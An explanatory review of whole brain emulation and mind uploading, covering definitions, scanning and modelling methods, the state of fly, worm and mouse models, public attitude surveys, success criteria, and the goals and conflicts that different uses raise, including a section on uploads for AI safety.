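# Uploaded and emulated minds: goals, design requirements and welfare

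## What is an emulated mind, and how would one be made?

A whole brain emulation is a proposed computer model that copies the causal workings of an entire brain closely enough to behave as that brain would have. When the brain belongs to a particular person and the aim is to reproduce that person's mind, the model is called an upload, and the biological person is its original. The idea has long appeared in science fiction, but laboratory work on it is recent. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Researchers have modeled nearly the whole brain of a fruit fly, but whether that model counts as an emulation depends on how the term is defined.

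### Simulation and emulation

The usual definitions of emulation and simulation come from the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). An emulation reproduces a system's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation reproduces only some of the system's properties, often just its outward results.

The word "emulation" comes from computing. Suppose someone wants to play a 1980s console game on a modern laptop. A programmer could write a new game that looks and plays like the old one. This simulation would match the original wherever the programmer thought to check. Or the programmer could write an emulator, which is software that reproduces the console's processor and memory and runs the original game code. The emulator will also run cartridges the programmer has never seen, including their bugs. It still leaves out a great deal, such as the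 voltages inside the console's chips, because only the stored bits and the rules for changing them matter to the game.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with state X and rule F simulates the system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states.

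This definition is hard to apply to brains because even three neurons can behave chaotically. Tiny differences then grow until two runs diverge, so no model could track a brain indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met this standard would do something the original might have done, but not exactly what it would have done.

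Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show why the distinction matters for people. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make up a memory, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

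A generic emulation would not be an upload, because it behaves like a normal member of its species but not like any particular individual. An individual emulation matches one brain better than any other.

### From a brain to a running model

The first step is to record the brain's activity while it is alive, because that activity can't be recovered later. In animals, researchers do this by adding a gene for a fluorescent sensor that brightens when a neuron is active, or by inserting electrodes. They can also switch chosen neurons on and off with light, a technique called optogenetics, to learn which neurons drive which others.

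After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope, a process that destroys the brain. The images have to show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Participants in the Oxford workshop thought a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres would be enough.

Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an explainer on fly models, describes the connectome as a large table in which each entry counts the synapses from one neuron to another. The table is not a working model, because it omits how strong each synapse is, how long it delays a signal and how each cell responds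 to the current it receives.

Supplying those properties is the hard part, because electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules that set them. Modellers can adjust the missing values until the model reproduces recorded activity, or infer them from a cell's type and shape. They can also try to see the molecules directly with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and labelled proteins. Modellers must also decide how detailed each model neuron should be. The simplest common choice, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires on reaching a threshold. More detailed models simulate the ion channels in the cell's membrane.

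Modellers connect the finished model to a simulated body in simulated surroundings, or to a robot, so that it has something to sense and something to move. They compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, and its behaviour with the animal's. If either comparison shows a mismatch, something is missing from the data or wrong with the model, and they repeat the process.

The method described so far is scan-and-copy, in which a complete model is built from a scan of a brain that has stopped working, and then run. Gradual replacement would instead swap a living brain's parts for artificial ones, a few at a time, while the brain kept working.

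### What the project takes for granted

Sandberg and Bostrom list several assumptions behind their proposal. One is computability, meaning that a computer can calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour. They also assume that engineers need to know only the parts and their local interactions, not how intelligence arises from neurons, just as the console programmer need not understand the games. Scientists must be able to describe each part well enough to model it accurately, and a practical computer must be able to run the whole model. The last assumption, brain-centredness, is that the model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body.

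The most important assumption is scale separation, which holds when events below some level of detail can be summarised without changing the behaviour above it. A computer has this property, since its logic does not depend on the path of any one electron. In a turbulent fluid, however, predicting the large eddies requires calculating the small ones as well. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles turbulence in this respect. They also cite evidence that stimulating single neurons can influence an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances sometimes affect behaviour.

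In an informal poll at their workshop, participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites. The poll only included people interested enough in emulation to attend. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details are necessary as a central, unresolved question.

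None of this settles whether an emulation would experience anything. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on a system's causal organisation and not on its material, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a person in pain would be in pain. The main rival view holds that consciousness depends on biological material. Its best-known defender, the philosopher John Searle, argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists reply that a calculator really does add, and that minds may be like addition in this respect. Sandberg and Bostrom need functionalism, or something close to it, to claim that an emulation would be conscious, but not to claim that it could do a person's job. They add that apparent success would be persuasive evidence that minds can run on other materials. A follower of Searle has little reason to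 agree, since an emulation could behave perfectly on either view.

### Where the science stands

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed five species. The table gives approximate figures, most of them as of late 2025.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution | Neurons recorded individually | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten reconstructions | Half the nervous system, about twice a second | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
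| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | 70–80% of the brain, about once a second | Single circuits, one of them driving a robot |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brain and nerve cord | Much of the upper brain, about ten times a second | Nearly the whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million, all in the cortex, twice a second | Detailed patches of cortex |
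| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, under a millionth of the brain | About 100 at once, during surgery | Brain-sized networks without a real wiring map |

No species has a complete entry in every column. Even the recordings that cover most of a brain last only minutes or hours, and they sample activity only once or twice a second, though many neurons fire far faster than that.

The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. The lower part of that range is plausible only if the cost per neuron falls far below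 $100. Most of the expense has come from people correcting the tracing, but better software is now bringing that cost down towards the cost of the imaging.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a mouse brain would need one to two terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second). A human brain would need about a thousand times as much of each. Memory and the links between processors are the tightest constraints. Simulations of roughly the right size already exist. One Japanese group ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, 578 times slower than real time.

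Models that aim for more biological realism cover much less. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one, built at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in 2020, that represents a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 neurons modelled in detail and 179,000 simpler ones around them. The team inferred the connections from several experimental datasets and adjusted them until the model's neurons fired much like those recorded in live mice. Other researchers later found that some of the model's electrical responses did not match such recordings, and they improved the fit by changing connection strengths and adding feedback connections. The model simulates typical mouse cortex rather than the cortex of any particular mouse.

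Data is scarce, even for the worm. Its wiring diagram was published in 1986, but no model yet reproduces everything a worm does. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the animals' neural activity for about 20 seconds at most. If the group's scaling trend holds, extending the forecast from roughly 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The wiring diagram doesn't make up for the missing recordings. When other researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched the rest, signals often travelled along routes that the researchers could not have predicted from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

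The shortage of neural recordings may be permanent in mammals. Brain tissue scatters light, so imaging can resolve individual cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no method for recording every neuron at once. They propose learning from worms, fish and flies how to predict a neuron's function from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains. Any human upload would depend on these predictions being right, because there would be no full recording of the person's living brain to check them against.

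### The flies of 2026

Claims about emulation exceed the evidence most in the case of the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,400 fly neurons and some 50 million synapses. Every neuron had the same electrical properties. The strength of each connection was its synapse count multiplied by a single constant, which the team set so that activating the fly's sugar sensors produced the right response in a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube. With only that constant adjusted, the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. This is impressive for such a crude model, though the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and grooming. The model also left out direct electrical connections between cells and most chemical modulation, and its neurons did not fire until stimulated.

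In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had given this brain a virtual body. A video showed a virtual fly stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The story was widely reported, including in Russian in Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026).

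The evidence for this is thin. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon published the code for the brain model, which is based on the 2024 paper, but had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Outsiders need that link to judge the claim. The wiring map behind the 2024 model covers the brain but not the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries motor signals to the body. Something else must have turned the brain's output into coordinated leg movements, and a video cannot show how much of the behaviour came from it. Futurism also gave the model's accuracy as 95 per cent, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues give 91. Shiu, one of those colleagues, holds equity in Eon, as the web edition discloses.

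It is also doubtful that the 2024 fly brain model counts as an emulation. The web edition of the report requires a minimal brain emulation to include at least 95 per cent of the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent the diversity of cell types and run at the speed of neural firing. If a fly brain has 140,000 neurons, the 2024 model contains 91 per cent of them. That meets the 90 per cent threshold in the report's October 2025 version but not the newer 95 per cent threshold. The model also represents the diversity of cell types poorly, because its neurons all share the same properties. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum requirements would not make a model faithful.

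A second wave of demonstrations followed in September, after the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that enthusiasts soon had its more than 166,000 neurons playing Doom and Super Mario 64. Some onlookers worried that people were torturing a digital insect. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In one, the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber. Its creator said that it was overtrained on a single track and failed on others, and it made little use of what the fly was supposed to see. Other projects attached a flexible learning program to the connectome, and that program could produce most of the behaviour itself. With the nerve cord mapped, modellers can now run a better test by routing a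 simulated brain's commands to a virtual body through wiring copied from a fly. Mineault writes that getting the full loop from sensation to movement to run through an intact connectome "remains a research-grade problem."

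## What do people want from uploading, and what would each goal require?

Neuroscientists, doctors, employers and people who are dying could all have a use for brain emulation, but how closely an emulation must match a particular brain depends on its purpose. A model good enough for studying sleep might be worthless to someone who hopes to outlive their body.

### The goals and who holds them

The best-known goal is personal survival. A person whose body is failing may want to go on living as an upload, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "digital immortality". They also mention backups, which a healthy person could keep in case of an accident. Other people care most about their families. A dying mother may want to be there for her children, and her children may want to keep her. These wishes can require different things, since an upload that talks just as she did might comfort the children even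 if she has not survived.

Doctors might use emulation to replace brain function that a patient has lost. In *From Structure to Self*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene (2025) considers medical uses ranging from neuroprosthetics, which take over the work of a damaged part of the nervous system, to a prosthesis for the whole brain. Enhancement would give people abilities they never had, such as a much larger memory.

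Some goals do not depend on anyone wanting to be uploaded. Neuroscientists would like an emulated brain to experiment on. Employers could train one worker and copy them thousands of times. The economist Robin Hanson has described in detail an economy based on such copying. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that uploads of trusted people, thinking faster than biological humans can, would help keep it safe.

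### What the public wants

Few researchers have asked the public about any of this. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, recruited 128 people, mostly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a site that told the stories of two fictional uploads, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, and answered questions as they went. Thirty-eight per cent said they would upload if their bodies were dying.

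In a 2020 online survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said they would. The difference is weak evidence for Thornton and colleagues' view that uploading is becoming more popular. The gap is about 12 percentage points, and with samples this small its margin of error is about 13. The later group had also just watched the clips, and the study had no control group that answered without watching them.

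The participants also ranked their top three from a list of 13 appealing features of uploading, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Being there for loved ones after death scored highest with 165 points, followed by greater happiness with 98 and freedom from physical pain with 81. Better cognitive abilities got only 32. That low score fits a 2016 Pew Research Center poll, cited by Thornton and colleagues, in which about two thirds of Americans did not want brain implants that boost the concentration of healthy people.

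The list had no option for simply staying alive, so the ranking can't show whether people value their families above their own survival. Participants also mentioned loved ones most often when they described in their own words what would make life as an upload worth living, but answering that question also meant assuming they would survive.

Of the participants, 41 per cent preferred a fixed term of extra life whose length they would decide, over a third preferred to live forever, and just under a quarter wanted neither. Those who preferred a fixed term often feared becoming bored or lonely, or being unable to die. Most participants wanted to survive as an original, though 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. Before answering this question, they watched a clip in which an upload says that copies are "not us", which may have put some of them off the idea of being copied.

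### Who approves of uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot and three further studies, with 952 people in total, on whether people find uploading morally acceptable. Everyone read a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. The scientist's body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged his conduct, for example by rating whether he had acted in a morally correct way.

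The pilot used 268 Americans recruited online. For the next two studies, the team tested 160 and then 221 visitors in a temporary laboratory at a public library in Espoo, Finland. The last study was an online survey of 303 people reached through Finnish student associations.

In the first library experiment, the team randomly varied whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, they varied whether his heart stopped and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. None of these changes had a detectable effect. But only about 40 people read each version of the first story, so the team could easily have missed a modest effect.

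The participants' interests and values predicted their answers better. In the Finnish studies, approval was 0.21 to 0.29 points higher for each extra point of interest in science fiction, with both measured on seven-point scales. It was 0.14 to 0.27 points lower for each extra point of moral importance given to purity, which the questionnaire links to things like chastity. People who are easily disgusted by sexual matters also approved less. These effects are small. In the student survey, measures of this kind explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in approval.

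Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who fear death, and people who condemn suicide, were more likely to approve of uploading, but both findings are shaky. The link with fear of death was no longer statistically significant once the team accounted for disgust, and the link with condemning suicide disappeared once they accounted for moral values. The direction of the suicide finding is also unclear, because the paper describes high scores on the scale as greater approval of suicide. If that description is correct, people who accept suicide were more likely to approve of uploading.

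A later survey of 1,007 English speakers produced two papers. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) reported a preregistered analysis in which approval of uploading was associated with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate other people for one's own ends, but not with psychopathy. The paper concluded that antisocial people might be disproportionately likely to adopt uploading, but the data don't support this, because someone can approve of what a fictional scientist does without wanting to do it themselves.

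The other paper, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), is an exploratory analysis of the same survey. Average approval of uploading was 4.58 out of 7 among people who expected no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in one. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things were also slightly less approving. These results would fit with uploading appealing to people as a substitute for an afterlife. But the three afterlife groups differ by less than a point, and even the believers' average was close to neutral.

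None of these studies asked how much of a person an upload could lose and still be worth having.

### What would count as success?

Sandberg and Bostrom set out nine criteria for success.

| Criterion | When a project meets it |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | Scientists have an inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | They have a high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
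| 2. Brain database | They have combined the scan with the parts list, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | The running model produces a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4. Species-generic brain emulation | The model behaves and learns in all the ways that are normal for the species |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | The model's activity is more like that of one particular brain than any other, and it keeps most of that brain's memories and skills |
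| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The emulation can fill a particular social role, such as a job. In the limiting case, people who know the original can't tell the two apart |
| 6b. Mind emulation | The emulation has experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | The emulation continues the original person's existence, so that the original has a self-interested reason to care what happens to it |

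Projects that meet only criteria 1a to 2 have reached useful milestones but have no emulation to run. Researchers can test criteria 3 to 5 by measuring activity and behaviour, but 6a to 6c are harder to assess. An employer could check whether an upload does a job (6a), but judging 6b requires deciding whether minds can exist in materials other than brain tissue, and judging 6c requires a theory of personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even an exact physical duplicate of a brain might fail 6c. They say it is not obvious how 6a, 6b and 6c relate to one another, or whether an emulation that met criteria 4 and 5 would automatically meet them, and they leave all three largely unexamined.

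A project can meet a higher-numbered goal without meeting every lower-numbered one. For example, a generic emulation that trained as a nurse could meet 6a without meeting 5.

### A laboratory, an employer and a dying man

A laboratory studying how human brains fall asleep could emulate any healthy brain. Criterion 3 is enough if the researchers are interested only in sleep, but they would need criterion 4 to study how the brain learns as well. They could fill gaps in one donor's scan with averages from other people, and losing the donor's memories might not harm the experiment.

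An employer who wants a particular surgeon's skill needs an upload that meets criterion 6a, but only for surgery. It must make the surgical decisions she would make, including in cases unlike any she has seen, but it doesn't need memories of her personal life. The engineers might have to come close to criterion 5 anyway, because nobody knows how to copy a person's expertise without copying the rest. The employer has no other reason to want criterion 5, though, and a generic emulation that had gone through medical school would do just as well if it operated as skilfully.

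A dying man who wants to live on needs an upload that meets criterion 6c, because an upload could convince his whole family and still not be him. He also needs 6b if he wants to experience his continued life. He is stricter than the employer about identity, but he could accept losses of ability that would ruin the employer's project. A surgeon who can no longer operate after a stroke is still alive, and most people in her position would prefer that to death.

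So whether an emulation must be tailored to an individual depends on its purpose. The laboratory doesn't need a tailored emulation, and the employer needs one that matches the individual in a single skill. The dying man needs one that preserves whatever makes him the person he is, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not assign goals to criteria, but their definitions suggest the lowest criterion that would satisfy each goal.

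| Goal | Lowest criterion that would satisfy it | Must it be fitted to one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain research | 2 for structure, 3 for basic activity, 4 for behaviour and learning | No, unless the research is about one patient |
| Replacing a damaged part of the brain | None applies, because the patient needs only a working model of the missing part | At least where the part connects to the patient's own brain |
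| Replacing a whole brain | 6b and 6c | Yes |
| Copyable labour in an ordinary job | 6a, starting from 4 | No |
| Copyable labour with one expert's skill | 6a, probably starting from 5 | For that skill |
| Keeping a loved one | 6a in its limiting case if resemblance is enough, otherwise 6b and 6c | Yes |
| Being there for loved ones | 6b and 6c | Yes |
| Personal survival, including by backup | 6b and 6c | Yes |
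| Enhancing an existing person | 6b and 6c, plus the new abilities | Yes |
| Trusted human judgement for AI safety | 6a, probably starting from 5 | Yes, if the trust rests on a particular person's record |

### From goals to data

Koene argues that the work of turning a connectome into a running model depends on the goal. The goal determines how finely researchers must scan, what they must label in the scan, what activity they must record and how they should test the result. For medical uses, he would want evidence of both cognitive ability and a preserved sense of self.

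Sandberg and Bostrom use ordinary computers to illustrate how the level of detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. If someone only wants the answer to a calculation, the emulator can skip many of the original machine's steps and use a different method. But if someone wants to reproduce an old analogue video effect, the emulator may have to model the electronics in detail.

The goal alone does not always determine the requirements, though. Koene points out that the test for survival depends on assumptions about the philosophy of mind. Two patients who both want to survive may therefore need different things. One might be satisfied with an upload that had her memories and character. The other might think that no copy could be him, however accurate, and accept only gradual replacement.

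Even the designer of a modest prosthesis has to decide what to reproduce. *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* (Koene, 2006) asks whether artificial neurons need only turn the same inputs into the same outputs, or whether they should also respond as living tissue does to temperature, oxygen and other chemicals. Leaving out the effects of hormones might change the patient's moods. Leaving out the effects of low oxygen might be an improvement for the patient, but a laboratory studying stroke would need to keep them because they are what it studies.

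### Could uploads help to make AI safe?

Using uploads for AI safety is the only goal with a deadline, which is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The makers of AGI may not be able to ensure that it does what they want. Uploads of trusted people might do safety research or supervise AI systems, with many copies working quickly in parallel. Researchers might also study an upload to learn how human values work. The most ambitious proposal is to enhance an upload step by step until it is far more intelligent than any human, in the hope that it will keep its human values.

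A rough assessment made in 2026 concluded that uploads would probably come too late. It estimated that AGI was less than 20 years away, probably five to ten, and that human emulation would take longer. AGI could speed up the remaining research, but much of the work is physical. Lab-grown neurons, which researchers might need to work out how brain cells change over time, take one to three months to mature. Preparing a brain chemically for scanning takes several weeks. Scanning a human brain within a year might require 16,000 microscopes, and any responsible team would want to try the whole process on a mouse before destroying a person's brain. All this might take about six months if everything worked the first time, but more realistically over a year. By then AGI might already have determined the outcome, for better or worse.

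The uploads would also be expensive to run. The 2026 assessment estimates that each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. At the central figure of 20,000 chips, rented at $2 an hour each, an upload would cost $40,000 an hour. Delays in signals between chips might limit it to about five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost at least $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. Better compression could narrow the gap, but AGI would presumably get cheaper too.

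It is also unclear whether the uploads would deserve the trust placed in them. Drugs and lack of sleep change how people think, and small errors in modelling how synapses change might alter an upload's thinking too. Engineers might also fill gaps in the scan by training parts of the model until it performed well. That might be acceptable for the sleep laboratory, but it would defeat the purpose of using uploads for AI safety. Those uploads are supposed to be trustworthy because they are human, and the trained parts would not have come from a human brain.

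The proposal looks better if governments halt AI development for long enough to build uploads. Even then, money spent now might not bring uploads much sooner. The 2026 assessment estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring them forward by about nine days. Estimates like this multiply one guess by another, and the argument about timing depends heavily on the forecast for AGI. It would be much weaker if AGI were 50 years away.

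Emulation research could also make matters worse. Neuroscientists may discover how parts of the brain learn long before they can emulate a person, and AI developers could use those discoveries. The 2026 assessment estimates that a $100 million programme would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The effect is likely to be larger if the brain's learning methods are still far ahead of AI's. Mapping the brain's wiring is probably less risky than working out its learning rules, but an upload would need both.

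### When goals conflict

A single project may have to serve people who want different things. Suppose a company pays to upload a surgeon because it needs her skill, and she agrees because she hopes to live on. They may disagree about when to scan her. Scanning destroys her brain, so she will want to wait until she is dying, but the company would rather scan her at her peak, before age or illness affects her work.

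The surgeon and the company may also disagree about what to preserve. Her memories of her parents are of no use to the company, so it has little reason to pay for the extra scanning and testing that would keep them intact. If the engineers build several versions of the model, the company will pick the one that performs surgery best, even if another is more like her. The company would see this as ordinary quality control, but the discarded version may have been her best chance of survival. Koene lists discarding imperfect emulations during this kind of selection among the field's ethical problems.

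Success would not end the conflict. If she is like the 41 per cent of Thornton's participants who preferred a fixed term of extra life, she will want to decide when her life as an upload ends. A company that has spent a great deal of money on her will want her to keep working. The participants seem to have recognised this kind of problem. When they ranked their worries about uploading, mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points. Hacking and loss of privacy got 66, and "ownership of my mind" got 64.

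Patients can come into conflict with doctors and relatives even when nobody is trying to make a profit. Koene suggested in 2006 that the designers of a prosthesis could choose functions they consider desirable or healthy, and recognised that this raises an ethical issue. A family might ask for their father back without his temper, but he might regard an upload without it as somebody else.

An AI safety project could have the same problem with its volunteers. It needs them to stay as reliable as they were when they were scanned. But people change over time, and an upload might come to disagree with the project or want to stop working.

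## Which features must be copied from the individual brain?

A dying man who hopes to survive as an upload needs one fitted to him, but much of it could come from other people's brains. The pores that let sodium into his neurons open and close in about the same way as everyone else's, so engineers could measure them once, in donated tissue, and reuse the results in every emulation. To copy his memory of his wedding, they would need data from his own brain.

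### A library and a scan

Two of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria already reflect this division. The same parts list could be used for the whole species, but the complete scan has to come from the individual.

A feature needs to be copied from the scan only if it differs between people and the difference affects their memories, skills or character. Even a feature that is essential to the brain need not be copied if it doesn't meet this test. For example, nobody can think without a blood supply, but an upload doesn't need a copy of the original person's arteries.

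| Feature | Likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How each type of ion channel responds to voltage | Library | People build their channels from nearly the same genes |
| Typical electrical behaviour of each cell type | Library | Once a scan has identified a cell's type, engineers can look up the rest |
| Rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken | Library | Learning changes the synapses, and probably not the rules |
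| Connections between whole brain regions | Mostly library | The broad layout is common to the species |
| Which neurons connect to which | Scan | Chance and experience shape the details |
| Strengths of synapses | Scan | Experience adjusts them, and most neuroscientists think memory depends on them |
| How readily each neuron fires | Perhaps scan | Learning may alter a neuron's ion channels as well as its synapses |
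| Molecular states inside cells and synapses | Disputed | They may store information of their own, or only help to set synaptic strengths |
| Hormones and other chemicals that alter mood | Library for their effects, perhaps scan for a person's usual levels | The chemistry is common to everyone, but temperament is not |
| Electrical activity at the moment of death | Neither | Long-term memories survive when the activity stops |

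The evidence is clearest for the last row. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) notes that long-term memories survive this. An upload could presumably also start with fresh activity and lose only the original's most recent thoughts.

The entry for cell types is less certain. If learning changes how readily a neuron fires, two neurons of the same type in the same brain could respond differently to the same input, and an electron microscope would not show why. Genes also vary a little between people, so the library might need several versions of some parts. A DNA sample could help engineers choose between them.

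### Eleven levels of detail

The more detailed the model has to be, the more the scan must show. Sandberg and Bostrom use a list of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at their workshop. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds to the one before.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI |
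| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions, joined in the pattern common to the species |
| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and chemical modulation |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites in each part of a cell |
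| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins assemble |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the assembled proteins are |
| 10. Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models near the top of the list need little computing power, but their builders have to understand what each part of the brain does. Models near the bottom rely on well-understood physics but need enormous amounts of data and computing power.

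Most participants in the workshop's poll favoured levels 4 to 6. Two hoped a less detailed model would do, and two thought some elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because their builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out.

The participants also disagreed about how detailed a model must be to capture what is specific to one brain. Fiala thought it needs at least level 4, while others thought it needs at least level 5. Fiala also thought that reproducing everything the brain computes probably takes level 6 or a more detailed level. Both of his claims can be true if the finer details are much the same in everyone. The scan would then supply the wiring and the state of each synapse, and the library would supply the chemistry. If the others are right, the scan must also show properties of each neuron's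 membrane, which is much harder. The roadmap presents these views as opinions and cites no experiment that decides between them.

### What a fly's wiring can predict

Two fly models published in 2024 are the best tests so far of how much a library can supply. The first is the feeding and grooming model described earlier, whose library of cells had a single entry. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made every neuron obey the same equation:

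dv/dt = (g − (v − V))/T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts and T is a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The input g fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Each time another neuron fires, it raises g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if its transmitter is excitatory, or lowers g by the same amount if it is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

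The model's success depended on the wiring. When the team activated the fly's sugar sensors in the model, a motor neuron that lifts the feeding tube fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, that neuron fired in only one run out of 100.

The team then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its feeding tube, and tested the predictions by using light to activate each type in live flies. Of the 11 types predicted to have this effect, 10 did. So did four of the 95 types predicted not to. The predictions were therefore 95 per cent accurate, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87 per cent accurate, because only 14 types had any effect. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls from 91 to 84 per cent.

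A more impressive result concerned a group of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and live flies behaved as predicted.

The model's errors also suggest which features it lacks. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and it may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them. Another type, Usnea, probably signals with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that the model leaves out. Baseline firing and peptide signalling may be so similar in every fly that nobody would need to measure them in the particular fly being copied.

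*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used a richer library. Its model covers the circuits that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and response speed, and each pair of connected types has its own strength per synapse. This leaves only 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections.

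The team set those unknown numbers by using deep learning to train the network to detect motion in video clips until it did so well, rather than by measuring them or fitting them to neural recordings. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction across these versions was right for all 32. The model also identified the cells that detect the direction of movement, but it was wrong about how one type, Tm4, responds to brief flashes.

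The team also tested which ingredients it could do without:

- With random cell properties, the model still predicted light and dark preferences but did poorly on direction.
- With the wiring between cell types but not between individual neurons, its predictions were poor.
- Reducing the library to excitatory, inhibitory and mixed cells made it about as bad as a model with random properties.
- Merging the four subtypes of each main motion-detecting cell did no harm.

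For this circuit, then, the library needs many entries, but nowhere near one for every neuron.

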